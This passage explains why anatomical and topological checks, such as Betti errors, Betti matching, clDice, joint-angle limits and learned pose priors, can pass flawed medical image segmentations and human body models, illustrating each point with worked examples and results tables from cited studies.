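The benefit may be smaller on familiar images. In *Evaluation of Anatomical Shape Priors in Deep Learning-Based Cardiac Multi-Compartment Segmentation*, Hudler, Thaler and Urschler (2026) added hand-crafted information about typical heart shapes to networks for CT scans. They found small, inconsistent improvements at best, and often worse results than with an ordinary network. They suggest the ordinary network had already learned much of this anatomy from its training data.

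Another option is to design the output so that some errors cannot occur. *Mask-HybridGNet* (2026) represents each outline as a set of connected points, so its boundaries are always closed and unbroken. It still processes two-dimensional slices, so the problem of comparing neighbouring slices remains.

The clearest test of what anatomical rules leave out is *Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Spatio-Temporal Echocardiography Segmentation* (Judge, Duchateau and colleagues, 2025), which extended the 2024 method to more than 31,000 ultrasound videos and tested it on 128 others with expert masks. The study measured how well each mask located the two points where the mitral valve, at the base of the left ventricle, meets the heart wall. It counted a frame as a mistake if either point was more than 7.5 mm from its true position. The average heartbeat had about 35 frames.

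| Training | Videos with every frame valid | Videos consistent over time | Valve mistakes per heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 27.3% | 23.4% | 5.4 |
| nnU-Net | 48.4% | 46.9% | 0.6 |
| Reward for anatomy | 98.4% | 78.1% | 4.6 |
| Rewards for anatomy and valve position | 96.9% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for inconsistency | 97.7% | 88.3% | 1.2 |

Rewarding one network for valid anatomy made almost all of its videos valid but barely improved how accurately it located the valve. nnU-Net produced half as many valid videos but made far fewer valve mistakes. A user who chose between the two networks by counting broken rules would have picked the one much worse at finding the valve.

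The repair ignores the image, so Judge and colleagues kept a repaired mask for training only if it closely resembled the original. They needed a separate reward to teach the network to locate the valve, and they trained it on 777 masks in which people had checked the valve's position.

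## Topological constraints: the right number of parts in the wrong places

Eight of the sixteen heart rules count holes or pieces. These counts describe a mask's topology, which stays the same when a shape bends or stretches without tearing. They matter most in branching structures such as blood vessels and airways, where a one-pixel gap disconnects everything beyond it but hardly changes the Dice score. Researchers therefore use topology to train and score segmentation networks. Several of their measures compare only the number of parts, so a mask can satisfy them with its parts in the wrong places.

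### Counting pieces and holes

Betti numbers count the topological features of a shape. β<sub>0</sub> is the number of connected pieces, and β<sub>1</sub> is the number of loops, which in a flat mask are holes. In three dimensions, β<sub>2</sub> is the number of enclosed cavities. The letter "i" has two pieces and no holes, the figure 8 has one piece and two holes, and a ring of heart muscle has one piece and one hole.

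The Betti error is the difference between a mask's counts and the reference's:

$$e_k = \left|\beta_k^{\text{mask}} - \beta_k^{\text{reference}}\right|.$$

Some studies report the errors for pieces and holes separately, while others add or average them. In the drawing below, each # is a pixel in the structure.

```
Reference      Mask A         Mask B
.#######.      .######..      .#######.
.#.#####.      .#.######      .#####.#.
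.#######.      .#######.      .#######.
```

All three shapes have one piece and one hole, so both masks have a Betti error of zero. Each mask also shares 19 of its 20 pixels with the reference, which gives both a Dice score of 0.95. Mask A has a small error on its outline, but its hole is in the right place. In mask B, the real hole is filled and there is a false one at the other end.

The same thing happens with real networks. *Topologically faithful image segmentation via induced matching of persistence barcodes* (Stucki, Paetzold and colleagues, 2022) shows two predictions for one image that both have a Dice score of 0.92 and a Betti error of zero, although one has pieces and holes in the wrong places. As *TMAL* (2026) explains, a missing structure and an extra one can cancel out in the count.

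More errors can cancel if the counts are combined into a single number. The Euler characteristic is β<sub>0</sub> − β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>, so an extra piece and an extra hole together leave it unchanged. *Topology Optimization in Medical Image Segmentation with Fast χ Euler Characteristic* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses it because it is quick to compute, and calculates it separately in many small patches to preserve some information about location.

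### Following features as a threshold moves

A count is hard to use in training because slightly changing one pixel's probability usually leaves the number of holes the same, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Persistent homology solves this by measuring how close each feature is to appearing or disappearing.

The method keeps only the pixels whose probability in the network's output is at or above a threshold, which starts at 1. As the threshold falls, more pixels join the mask. Pieces appear and merge, and loops close and fill in. The method records the thresholds at which each piece or loop appears (its birth) and disappears (its death).

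Suppose a vessel shows up as two bright stretches with peak probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, joined by a faint stretch where the probability drops to 0.3. As the cutoff falls, the first piece appears at 0.9 and the second at 0.8. They merge at 0.3, where by convention the younger piece dies, so it lasts from 0.8 to 0.3. A cutoff of 0.5 would leave the vessel broken in two.

If the vessel should be one piece, training can shorten the second piece's life by raising the 0.3 or lowering the 0.8. Raising the 0.3 closes the gap, but lowering the 0.8 far enough erases the second half of the vessel. Either change gives the right count, so training also needs the ordinary pixel-by-pixel loss to favour closing the gap.

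The loss described earlier, which trained a network to draw the heart muscle as a ring, uses persistent homology with a fixed target of one piece and one hole. Berger, Fontana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse cubical complexes for efficient topology-preservation in image data* that this works only when people know the right topology in advance. For vessels and neurons, where the number of loops varies between images, a later loss takes its target from the reference annotation.

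That later loss pairs features of the prediction with features of the reference that appear and disappear at similar thresholds. But every pixel in a reference is either on or off, so all its features appear and disappear at the same two thresholds. Oner, Garin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation* that the reference therefore contributes only the number of features.

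Stucki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a road map that has four loops. Breaking one road joins two loops into one, and extending another splits a third loop in two, so the damaged map still has four. The older method pairs the damaged map's loops with the wrong loops in the reference, and training on those pairs can make the errors worse. On images of neurons, they found that more than 99% of the older method's loop matches were wrong.

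Oner and colleagues address this by making the threshold depend on position, so that features on one side of the image appear before those on the other. This distinguishes positions only along one direction, so they choose a new direction at random for each training step. To test the loss, they added 30 breaks and false connections to a map one at a time. The loss should rise after each new error, and their version had far fewer exceptions than the older one.

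### Matching by location

Betti matching, which Stucki and colleagues introduced, uses location more directly. For finished masks, it combines the prediction and the reference into one image that includes every pixel marked in either. A hole in the prediction matches a hole in the reference if both become the same hole in the combined image. The Betti matching error is the total number of unmatched features in the two masks.

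In the drawing, combining mask A with the reference leaves the hole open, so the two holes match and the error is 0. Combining mask B with the reference fills both holes, so neither has a match and the error is 2.

On aerial photographs of buildings, a network trained with an ordinary Dice loss had an average Betti error of 163 but an average matching error of 572. The Betti error compares only the number of features, so a missing feature and an invented one cancel out, whereas the matching error counts both. The difference therefore implies that an average of roughly 200 missing features were offset by invented ones.

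Using Betti matching as a training loss reduced the matching error on all six datasets that Stucki and colleagues tried. On the buildings dataset, the error fell to 489. On CREMI, a set of electron-microscope images of fruit-fly brain tissue, it fell from 150 to 130, while the Dice score barely changed (0.894 and 0.893). Most of the errors remained on both datasets.

The original program was slow and handled only flat images. *Efficient Betti Matching Enables Topology-Aware 3D Segmentation via Persistent Homology* (2024) extended it to three dimensions, and Berger and others adapted it to masks with several labels, including heart masks. Berger, Fontana and colleagues now skip parts of the image confidently identified as background, which made the calculation at least 6 times faster in their tests and reduced the computation required by a factor of up to 100. Training with this version reduced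 topological errors by up to 80% across six datasets without lowering overlap scores.

### Comparing centrelines

Another approach compares skeletons, the thin centrelines left after a program repeatedly shaves pixels off the outside of a shape. Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020), in *clDice*, designed a score for tubes and networks that asks how much of each skeleton lies inside the other mask. If *V<sub>P</sub>* and *V<sub>L</sub>* are the predicted and reference masks, and *S<sub>P</sub>* and *S<sub>L</sub>* their skeletons, then

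$$T_{\text{prec}} = \frac{|S_P \cap V_L|}{|S_P|}, \qquad T_{\text{sens}} = \frac{|S_L \cap V_P|}{|S_L|}, \qquad \text{clDice} = \frac{2\,T_{\text{prec}}\,T_{\text{sens}}}{T_{\text{prec}} + T_{\text{sens}}}.$$

A false branch in the prediction lowers the first fraction, and a missed branch lowers the second. A thin vessel counts as much as a thick one of the same length, whereas ordinary Dice gives the thick one more weight because it has more pixels.

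Shit and colleagues prove that two masks have the same topology if clDice equals 1 for both the structure and its background. The proof assumes that both can shrink to connected skeletons without knots or cavities. It guarantees nothing for a score of 0.99, and real predictions rarely reach 1.

The score is designed to tolerate errors in thickness. Shit and colleagues argue that limited errors in a vessel's radius don't affect diagnosis, whereas a missing segment could look like a stroke. This tolerance is reasonable for a map of the brain's blood supply, but it would not suit a doctor looking for a narrowed artery or measuring the thickness of the heart wall.

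Three simple errors show how the measures differ. The first is a one-pixel gap in a straight vessel 100 pixels long and 3 wide. The second is a vessel drawn 9 pixels wide instead of 3. The third is a ring of heart muscle, 10 pixels thick around a ventricle 40 pixels wide, drawn 8 pixels too far to one side.

| Error | Dice | Betti error | Betti matching error | clDice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel gap in a vessel | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
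| Vessel three times too wide | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Muscle ring 8 pixels off | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

Both Betti measures penalize the gap, which barely lowers the clDice score. Only Dice penalizes the vessel that is too wide. Less than half of the displaced ring overlaps the real muscle, but the ring still gets a perfect Betti matching score because its hole overlaps the real hole. Betti matching checks whether features correspond, which is a much weaker condition than correct position and size.

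### Testing the losses on brick walls

Papers that propose a topological loss usually report that it outperforms competing methods. In *TopoMortar*, Valverde, Koga and colleagues (2025) suspected that some of these gains had little to do with topology. For example, a new loss might help by compensating for a small dataset or poor labels, which ordinary methods can also do.

They built a dataset of 420 photographs of brick walls, in which the network has to label the mortar. The right topology is usually easy to see, because the mortar is connected and most bricks are holes in it. Networks train on either 50 images or 10, using labels drawn carefully by hand, produced automatically, or altered to imitate hurried drawing. Of the 350 test images, 50 resemble the training images, and the other 300 have shadows, graffiti, unfamiliar colours, tilted walls, or objects beside or in front of the bricks.

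With 50 training images, accurate labels and ordinary test images, there are few difficulties that a loss could benefit from, so an improvement is better evidence that the loss taught the network something about topology. The researchers trained nnU-Net with eight losses, six of them topological, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. The table gives the average Betti errors for this set-up on ordinary and unusual test images.

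| Loss | Pieces, ordinary | Holes, ordinary | Pieces, unusual | Holes, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Dice (standard) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 197 | 88 |
| RegionWise (not topological) | 5.7 | 6.0 | 220 | 88 |
| TopoLoss (persistent homology) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 193 | 99 |
| TOPO (distance maps) | 33.7 | 43.4 | 118 | 105 |
| Warping (distance maps) | 4.2 | 3.6 | 204 | 80 |
| clDice (skeletons) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 81 | 52 |
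| Skeleton Recall (skeletons) | 3.1 | 1.7 | 180 | 97 |
| cbDice (skeletons) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 233 | 106 |

The clDice loss improved every count, and it also did best when training images were few or labels were automatic. Skeleton Recall, which rewards a prediction for covering the reference's skeleton, was generally best with labels made to imitate hurried annotation. The other topological losses helped in only some settings. TOPO made few piece errors on unusual images because it marked too much of the wall as mortar.

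Ordinary methods were often just as useful as topological losses. Randomly changing the colours of the training images reduced the standard loss's piece error on unusual images from 197 to 70, lower than clDice achieved without the colour changes. Combining clDice with the colour changes reduced the error to 17. Training took 2.3 hours with the standard loss, 3.1 with clDice, 50 with TopoLoss and 152 with Warping.

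These results are based on counts, so missing and invented features could have cancelled each other out. To check, Valverde and colleagues also counted features inside a small window that they moved across each image. The local errors correlated with those for whole images at above 0.98. Whole-image counts therefore seem to have ranked the losses fairly on brick walls, though errors can still cancel out within a window. The comparison did not include Betti matching.

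### A better count from a worse mask

Counting holes failed on the CREMI neuron images, where each hole should correspond to an axon, the long fibre of a nerve cell. Valverde and colleagues trained models using the standard loss with and without data augmentation, which adds rotated, rescaled or noisy copies of the training images.

| Standard loss on CREMI | Hole-count error | Dice |
|---|---|---|
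| With augmentation | 2,371 | 0.81 |
| Without augmentation | 1,356 | 0.75 |

Leaving out augmentation seemed to improve the topology by more than 40%, even though the masks overlapped the reference less. The error compares only the total number of holes, so false holes can lower it. If the reference has 100 holes and a mask has 70, all of them real, the error is 30. Adding 20 false holes would reduce it to 10. The CREMI references contain many holes, and the networks trained without augmentation produced more false ones, which brought their totals closer to the reference.

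The errors varied from seed to seed, with standard deviations above 1,000, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But removing augmentation also lowered the hole-count error for four of the other seven losses. Valverde and colleagues conclude that CREMI is unsuitable for measuring errors in the number of holes. They add that a careful choice of seed could make any of the eight losses look best on this dataset, and that most earlier studies did not report using more than one seed.

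The reference holes are also partly artefacts. CREMI supplies a label for each neuron but not for the borders between them, so researchers generate the borders by labelling pixels within a chosen distance of a neuron's edge. Raising that distance from 3 to 4 made the labelled borders 33% larger and closed many of the small loops. In *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation*, Berger, Lux and colleagues (2024) warn about such artefacts and about the choice of whether to count pixels that touch only at a corner as connected.

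### Finding every bundle by marking too much

Comparing locations doesn't help much if any contact counts as a match. *Topology-Aware Training and Spatial Diagnostics for Fiber Bundle Segmentation in Tracer Histology* (Romero Avila, Bintsi and colleagues, 2026) studies slices of macaque brain in which a dye shows the paths of nerve fibres. Earlier work on these images counted a bundle of fibres as found if the prediction overlapped it by even one pixel. A prediction that covered the whole slice would therefore be counted as finding every bundle.

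One study trained the same network with four losses and chose a probability cutoff and a minimum piece size for each. The false discovery rate is the share of predicted pieces that touch no real bundle.

| Loss | Bundles found | False discovery rate | Dice | Piece-count error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Dice | 87.6% | 0.464 | 0.599 | 4.4 |
| clDice | 100% | 0.194 | 0.036 | 7.4 |
| Betti matching | 85.4% | 0.206 | 0.399 | 3.6 |
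| Topograph | 85.1% | 0.202 | 0.582 | 3.3 |

Topograph represents the regions of the two masks as a graph and penalises differences that change the topology. The model trained with the clDice loss, which had done best on the brick walls, found every bundle and had the lowest false discovery rate, but its masks barely overlapped the reference. A few very large patches could produce these results, because each patch would touch some real bundle and so count as correct.

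Romero Avila and colleagues then tried to find more of the sparse bundles by merging the predictions from Topograph and Betti matching. The merged mask included every pixel that either method had marked.

| Measure | Topograph alone | Merged with Betti matching |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse bundles found | 81.8% | 93.3% |
| False discovery rate | 0.296 | 0.509 |
| False pieces per slice | 3.6 | 18.6 |
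| Predicted area ÷ reference area | 0.94 | 3.34 |
| Predicted pixels far from any bundle | 10.8% | 46.6% |

Merging two masks can only add pixels, so it can't lose a bundle that either mask touched. Here it found more bundles by marking over three times the true area. The last row gives the share of predicted pixels more than 32 pixels (about 0.2 mm) from any annotated bundle, a measure the researchers introduced to expose this problem. They kept the unmerged predictions.

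The usual scoring also gives a perfect score to any slice with no bundles of a given type, which is another vacuous pass. In one brain, 8 of 33 slices had no bundles of moderate density. Averaging over slices gave a detection rate of 91% for these bundles, but the network had found only 70 of 87, or 80%.

### Cropped patches and thick vessels

Calculating the Betti error in small patches makes it harder for distant errors to cancel, but cropping can create errors of its own. *ContextLoss* (Schacht, Greving and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens when a prediction is correctly connected but slightly too thick. For example, if a vessel runs just outside a patch, the edge of a thicker prediction can reach into the patch and count as an extra piece, even though the whole image has the right number of pieces.

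Thick predictions with uneven outlines can also get misleadingly low clDice scores. Small bumps on the outline can produce extra branches in the skeleton, some of which end outside the reference. These branches lower the score just as falsely predicted vessels would.

Schacht and colleagues propose two measures that avoid these artefacts. One discards everything outside the reference mask before counting the pieces, and the other measures how much of the reference's skeleton the prediction covers. Both detect gaps well, but a prediction that marks the entire image would score perfectly on both because it leaves no gaps. The rule for finding fibre bundles has the same weakness.

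In Schacht and colleagues' experiments on images of the retina, giving their new loss more weight reduced the first measure's error to 1.4, compared with 2.5 for clDice. The predicted vessels also became thicker, and the Dice score fell from 82.2 to 80.6 out of 100. They consider this a good trade for better connections. They present the two measures as additions to the standard measures, which would reveal a mask that covered everything.

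### Location-aware measures need the answer

One could object that these examples only show that counting is a poor measure, and that better ones already exist. This is largely true for comparing networks on annotated scans. Betti matching would detect the misplaced hole in mask B, and Dice would detect the displaced muscle ring and the overgrown fibre bundles. Someone who reports several of these measures together would notice every error described so far.

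But like the Dice score, Betti matching and clDice need a reference segmentation, which a new patient's scan doesn't have. When the correct counts are known, a hospital can still check them, for example that the heart muscle has one piece and one hole, but mask B would pass that kind of check.

Training with a location-aware loss helps new patients indirectly, because the network makes fewer errors on scans it has never seen. Stucki and colleagues' results support this. However, the training does not show which of the new masks still contain errors. A Topograph loss of zero guarantees that a mask has the same topology as the reference, but calculating the loss requires a reference, which a new patient's scan does not have.

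Some methods work without a reference. *Jordan-Segmentable Masks* (2026) proposes a topological test that uses only the mask, and its examples include masks that pass although they deviate from the reference. Berger, Fontana and colleagues mention another method that matches features between predictions. It can reveal where predictions disagree, but not a false hole that they share.

Li and colleagues go further and correct the mask. During training, they use references to find the regions where a prediction has the wrong topology, remove those regions, and teach a second network to fill them in. The second network can then correct new masks without a reference. It learns from masks because, they argue, many topological errors occur where the image is blurred or dark and gives little information. There, the network has to rely on what similar structures usually look like. If it joins two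 ends of a vessel, it may repair a gap in the mask or hide a real blockage.

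## Models of the human body: every measurement in range, the combination impossible

Body models avoid the topological errors of segmentation masks, but they can still get sizes and angles wrong. Even if a program keeps each size and angle within its own permitted range, the resulting body can have proportions that nobody has or a pose that nobody could hold.

### A ball joint in every knee

SMPL, the standard model of the body's surface, takes 72 pose numbers and a shorter list of shape numbers, often ten. The pose numbers come in threes, one set for each of 24 joints. These include the pelvis, whose rotation turns the whole body. To place surface point *i*, the model calculates

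$$v_i = \sum_{k} w_{ik}\, G_k(\beta, \theta)\,\big(t_i + s_i(\beta) + p_i(\theta)\big),$$

where β is the list of shape numbers and θ the list of pose numbers. The brackets contain the point's position on the template and its adjustments for shape and pose, *G<sub>k</sub>* is the movement of bone *k*, and *w<sub>ik</sub>* is that bone's weight. A point in the crook of the elbow might follow the upper arm and the forearm equally, with weights of 0.5.

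This formula produces a body from any numbers. A real knee or elbow moves mainly in one direction, but *From Skin to Skeleton* explains that SMPL treats every joint as a ball joint that can turn about three axes. SMPL can therefore bend an elbow sideways as easily as forwards. Even if half of all rotations were possible at each of the 23 joints other than the pelvis, a pose with every rotation chosen at random would be possible only about once in 2<sup>23</sup>, or 8.4 million, tries.

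Programs that fit SMPL to a photograph search for numbers that match the picture. A knee bent backwards can match it as well as the true pose does, so the programs need some way to exclude impossible poses.

### One range for each angle

The simplest way to rule out impossible poses is to set a lower and an upper limit for each joint angle. *Pose-Conditioned Joint Angle Limits for 3D Human Pose Reconstruction* (Akhter and Black, 2015) reports that most earlier methods did this. It explains that such limits fail because how far you can bend your arm depends on whether it is in front of your body or behind your back.

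Suppose an elbow can bend by 150° with the arm in front and by 120° with the arm behind. A fixed limit of 150° would allow impossible poses behind the back, while a limit of 120° would rule out real ones in front. Medical textbooks don't solve this problem, because they give limits for only a few positions.

Joint limits are also harder to apply in SMPL because its pose parameters are not anatomical angles. When the model stands with its arms out, the elbow's rotation axes are parallel to the coordinate axes rather than aligned with the bones of the arm. An ordinary bend can therefore require rotation about several axes, so a program would have to convert the parameters into anatomical angles before applying the limits.

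### Two thighs of different lengths

Checking each measurement against its own range also fails for sizes. Suppose that thigh bones average 45 cm in length, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, and that the lengths of a person's left and right thigh bones are correlated at 0.95. A program accepts any length within two standard deviations of the average, from 40 to 50 cm. It checks each bone separately and ignores the correlation, so it accepts a person with a left thigh bone of 49.5 cm and a right one of 40.5 cm, a difference of 9 cm.

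The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is, given how the measurements vary together. For two measurements *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, expressed in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, it is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

For the mismatched thighs,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{3.24 + 6.156 + 3.24}{0.0975}} \approx 11.4.$$

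If both thighs were 49.5 cm long, the middle term would be subtracted instead of added, and *D* would be 1.8. Both people pass the range check, although this one is merely tall and the other is more than 11 standard deviations from the average.

Range checks also get weaker as a model includes more measurements. For one pair of measurements, the values with a Mahalanobis distance of 2 or less form a narrow ellipse that covers about 25% of the square accepted by the range check. With ten such pairs, each independent of the others, fewer than one in a million accepted combinations would be inside all ten ellipses.

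A large distance shows that a combination is rare, not that it is impossible. For example, a childhood injury can leave one leg much shorter than the other. The formula also assumes that the measurements form a roughly elliptical cloud. A shoulder's range of motion has a much more irregular outline, so Akhter and Black mapped its limits from recordings.

### Limits that depend on the limb above

Existing recordings of human movement rarely showed joints at their limits, so Akhter and Black recorded gymnasts, martial artists and other flexible people. In one exercise, participants held an upper arm still while they fully bent and straightened the elbow and turned the forearm inwards and outwards. They repeated this with the upper arm in many positions, did the same with their legs, and performed a range of stretches.

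The resulting test applies to a stick figure with 17 points. For the upper arms, upper legs and head, it uses each bone's direction relative to the torso, given as two angles like latitude and longitude. A table divides all directions into small cells and marks a cell as allowed if someone in the recordings reached it.

For the other bones, the limits depend on the direction of the bone above. With the upper arm in a given position, the recorded forearm directions cover half a sphere at most. Akhter and Black fit a flat plane that has all of these directions on one side. A new forearm must be on that side too, which means that

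$$b^{\mathsf T} n + d < 0,$$

where *b* is the forearm as an arrow from the elbow, *n* is an arrow perpendicular to the plane, and *d* sets the plane's position. The test then projects the forearm onto the plane, like a shadow, and checks that it falls within a rectangle drawn around the shadows of the recorded forearms.

Take a forearm of length 1 that points in the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8), with *n* = (0, 0, 1) and *d* = 0.2. The left side of the inequality is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the forearm is on the correct side. Its shadow is at (0.6, 0). If the rectangle for an arm in front of the body extends to 0.8 in the first coordinate, the forearm passes. If the rectangle for an arm behind the back extends only to 0.3, the same forearm fails. (These numbers are invented.)

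Akhter and Black also built limits from the CMU collection, a standard library of recorded movement. Those limits rejected about 12% of the 110 minutes of new recordings, all of which showed real people. The limits built from the new recordings rejected about 8% of the 9.5 hours in the CMU collection, where Akhter and Black found many mislabelled markers that had made some impossible poses look real. Limits learned from recordings can therefore be too strict where nobody moved far enough and too loose where the data contain errors.

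The test still has gaps. A rectangle can include corners that no recorded forearm reached, which is the problem with separate ranges on a smaller scale. The stick figure doesn't include how far a bone twists about its own length, so the test can't limit twisting. The test also checks each limb separately, so two arms can pass through each other. Akhter and Black left for later work how limbs that share a parent restrict each other and how the limits change during movement, when the body can briefly reach positions that it can't hold.

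### One photograph, several possible poses

Even a perfect test of this kind would not identify the pose in a photograph. Programs often start from the positions of the joints in the image, which don't include depth. If a bone has length *l* and looks *p* long in the image, measured on the same scale, then one end is nearer to the camera than the other by

$$\sqrt{l^2 - p^2},$$

but the formula does not show which end.

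Suppose a person faces the camera with an arm out to the side. The upper arm is 25 cm long but appears 24 cm long in the image. Since √(625 − 576) = 7, the elbow is either 7 cm in front of the shoulder or 7 cm behind it. Both positions are comfortable, so joint limits rule out neither. A figure with 17 points has 16 bones, and two choices for each would give 65,536 combinations.

Joint limits exclude many of these poses. When the knee is bent, the shin can go back but not forwards. Akhter and Black apply their test to every combination of bone directions for an arm or leg, and fix a bone's direction if the opposite one never gives a valid limb. For the remaining bones, they rely on which poses are common in recordings. They write that "no generic prior information about static body pose" is enough to guarantee a single correct answer.

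They tested their method on 10,000 poses from the CMU collection and ruled out any estimate that failed the joint test. After they aligned each estimate with the true pose, the joints were still off by an average of 34% of the backbone's length, or 17 cm for a 50 cm backbone. Two earlier methods had larger errors, 44% and 55%, and often produced impossible poses.

### Learning which poses are likely

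Later researchers replaced hand-built limits with learned priors, which use recordings to estimate how likely a whole pose is. A learned prior can capture relationships between any of the joints, including relationships nobody thought to write down.

*DPoser-X* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of pose prior. An adversarial prior trains one network to produce poses and a second to distinguish them from recorded ones. Pose-NDF and its successor NRDF learn how far a pose is from the nearest realistic one. VPoser is an autoencoder, like the one that repaired heart masks. The researchers' own model, DPoser, is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise added to recorded poses.

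They generated new poses from each prior and compared them with recorded ones. In the table, precision is the share of generated poses that resemble recorded ones, and recall is the share of recorded poses that the generated ones cover. The last column gives the average joint error, measured after alignment with the true pose, when a program used each prior to fit SMPL to 100 photographs.

| Prior | Precision | Recall | Error on photographs |
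|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.13 | 0.34 | 58.3 mm |
| VPoser | 0.29 | 0.42 | 58.1 mm |
| Adversarial (GAN-S) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 57.3 mm |
| Pose-NDF | 0.02 | 0.00 | 57.9 mm |
| NRDF | 0.03 | 0.99 | 57.4 mm |
| DPoser | 0.72 | 0.80 | 56.1 mm |

The priors differed greatly in how realistic their poses were, but their errors on photographs differed by only 2.3 mm. One reason may be that fitting a photograph is easier than generating a pose from noise, which Pose-NDF and NRDF did badly. Another is that a better description of how people pose in general adds little information about which of several likely poses the person in the photograph was in.

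Learned priors help more when much of the input is missing. In a test on hands, Lu and colleagues hid 60% of the points. Without a prior, the fitted hand matched the visible points to within 0.07 mm, but the hidden ones were off by 14.5 mm. With DPoser, the error at the hidden points fell to 5.2 mm.

In another test, the whole-body version, DPoser-X, completed each pose ten times with one whole hand hidden. On recordings of people handling objects, the average completion was off by 31 mm and the best of the ten by 22 mm, but identifying the best one required knowing the true pose.

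A strong prior can also replace a correct pose with a different plausible one. DPoser corrects a pose by adding noise and then removing it. A little noise leaves bad poses mostly uncorrected, while a lot of noise fixes them but can also turn good poses into what Lu and colleagues call "plausible yet unrelated poses". The best amount depends on how wrong the input is, which a user may not know.

DPoser models pose separately from body shape. Joint angles that place an arm beside a slim person's waist could make it pass through a heavier person's waist. Lu and colleagues adapted an older fitting method but left out its penalty for intersecting body parts, which they considered too intricate.

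### A skeleton inside the surface

*From Skin to Skeleton* introduces SKEL, a model that removes some of the impossible movements altogether. It keeps SMPL's surface but moves it with 46 pose parameters instead of 72. Its knees and elbows are hinges, so they can't bend sideways. The forearm twists as one of its two bones turns around the other, the shoulder blades slide over the ribs, and the spine bends in smooth curves.

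To learn where the bones go, the researchers placed virtual markers on the surfaces of SMPL bodies fitted to recordings of 113 people, then fitted an anatomical skeleton to the markers. They call the result a "pseudo-ground truth", because nobody can directly measure all the bones of a moving person. The fits were least reliable at the shoulder.

SKEL limits how each joint can move and adds ranges for some angles, including those of the knees, arms and spine, but these limits still allow some impossible combinations. The skeleton also does not determine the body around it. The researchers gave one skeleton body surfaces for weights of 70, 100 and 130 kg without changing any bone lengths.

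Building a rule into a model can also hide errors in whatever the model is used to measure. *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark for people in AI-generated videos, checks for limbs that stretch or shrink. It considered fitting SMPL with a single set of shape numbers for the whole video, but this would have kept every bone the same length even if the person's arm visibly grew, so it used a skeleton whose bones could change length from frame to frame.

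### Why a later benchmark went back to separate limits

HumanScore's developers also knew of Akhter and Black's limits, but they chose a fixed range for each joint angle because they wanted to know which joint was wrong, by how much and for how long. A single score for the whole pose would not show this. They add that learned limits depend on the recordings they are learned from and are hard to transfer from one skeleton to another.

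For each frame, the program fits a skeleton to the person and measures how far each angle goes beyond its anatomical range, after allowing an extra 15° for errors in the fit. It divides the excess by half the width of the range to get a severity between 0 and 1. The score for the video is

$$100\,(1 - 0.5\,f - 0.3\,s - 0.2\,r),$$

where *f* is the share of frames with a violation, *s* is the average severity in those frames, and *r* is the longest unbroken run of violations as a share of the video.

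Suppose an angle has a range of 0° to 120° and reaches 150° for 10 consecutive frames out of 100. After the allowance, the excess is 15°, so the severity is 15/60 = 0.25. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.075 − 0.02) = 85.5. A developer can trace the lost points to one joint and 10 frames.

With these simple limits, real videos scored 99.9 for joint ranges, while the 13 video generators scored from 58.9 to 86.8. In one generated video, a person bending backwards had an inverted elbow. Separate ranges are good enough to catch errors this large. Staying within them is much weaker evidence that a particular pose is possible, because the 15° allowance widens each range and the limits don't change with the position of the limb above.

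Other checks cover some of what the ranges miss. One detects places where the body's surface passes through itself. It excludes neighbouring parts and very small overlaps, and counts a frame as a violation if more than 1% of the triangles in the mesh collide. On this check, real videos scored 89.1, slightly below the best generator's 90.3. Real bodies don't pass through themselves, so at least some of the lost points must come from errors in fitting a body to the video or from ordinary contact, such as a hand resting on a hip.

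*HumanScore* reports three other checks that its developers tried and abandoned:

- **Contact with the ground.** Feet should not slide, float or sink into the floor, but estimates of depth from a single camera were too unreliable to test this.
- **Forces.** Joints should not need more force than muscles can supply, but the program could not tell how a person's weight was divided between the feet.
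- **Balance.** A stationary person's centre of mass should be above the area between the feet, but people who run or jump break this rule all the time.

The first two rules are true but need information that the video doesn't supply. The third is false for many ordinary movements.

### Generated hearts for testing devices

The same problem affects populations of bodies. Engineers use simulations to test heart valves and stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Scans provide a limited variety of anatomies, so some researchers generate more.

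Simulations are sensitive to topology. In *A Diffusion Model for Simulation Ready Coronary Anatomy with Morpho-skeletal Control*, Kadry, Gupta and colleagues (2024) generate coronary arteries and require the blood channel and any diseased tissue to be inside the vessel wall in every cross-section. Otherwise, the simulated artery can behave in ways that no real one would.

In *Probing the Limits and Capabilities of Diffusion Models*, the same group (Kadry, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model on masks of 512 whole hearts from CT scans and checked its output for 12 topological faults, such as two atria that touch. The generated hearts failed 18.0% of the checks. The real hearts failed 21.0%, because the network that segmented them had left small clusters of mislabelled voxels.

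The generated hearts scored better than the real ones on this measure. But most were close to average size, and the model failed to produce hearts at the edges of the real distribution. The topology checks could not detect this because a large heart and a small one have the same parts.

Researchers often compare generated and real anatomy with a separate histogram for each measurement, such as the volume of each chamber. These histograms would reveal a shortage of large hearts, but they can miss wrong combinations of measurements. If you list the left and right ventricular volumes of 100 real hearts in two columns and then shuffle one column, both histograms stay the same, but many of the hearts now combine a large ventricle from one person with a small one from another.

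An experiment by Kadry and colleagues shows a milder version of this. They wanted more hearts with a right ventricle larger than 115 mL, and had 47 real examples. They tried three methods, and discarded any result with a smaller right ventricle:

- generating entirely new hearts
- making small changes to the whole of a real heart
- replacing one ventricle of a real heart, along with the muscle, and leaving the rest alone

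They then compared 140 hearts from each method with the 47 real ones, using the volume, length and width of all four chambers together.

| Method | Topology checks failed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
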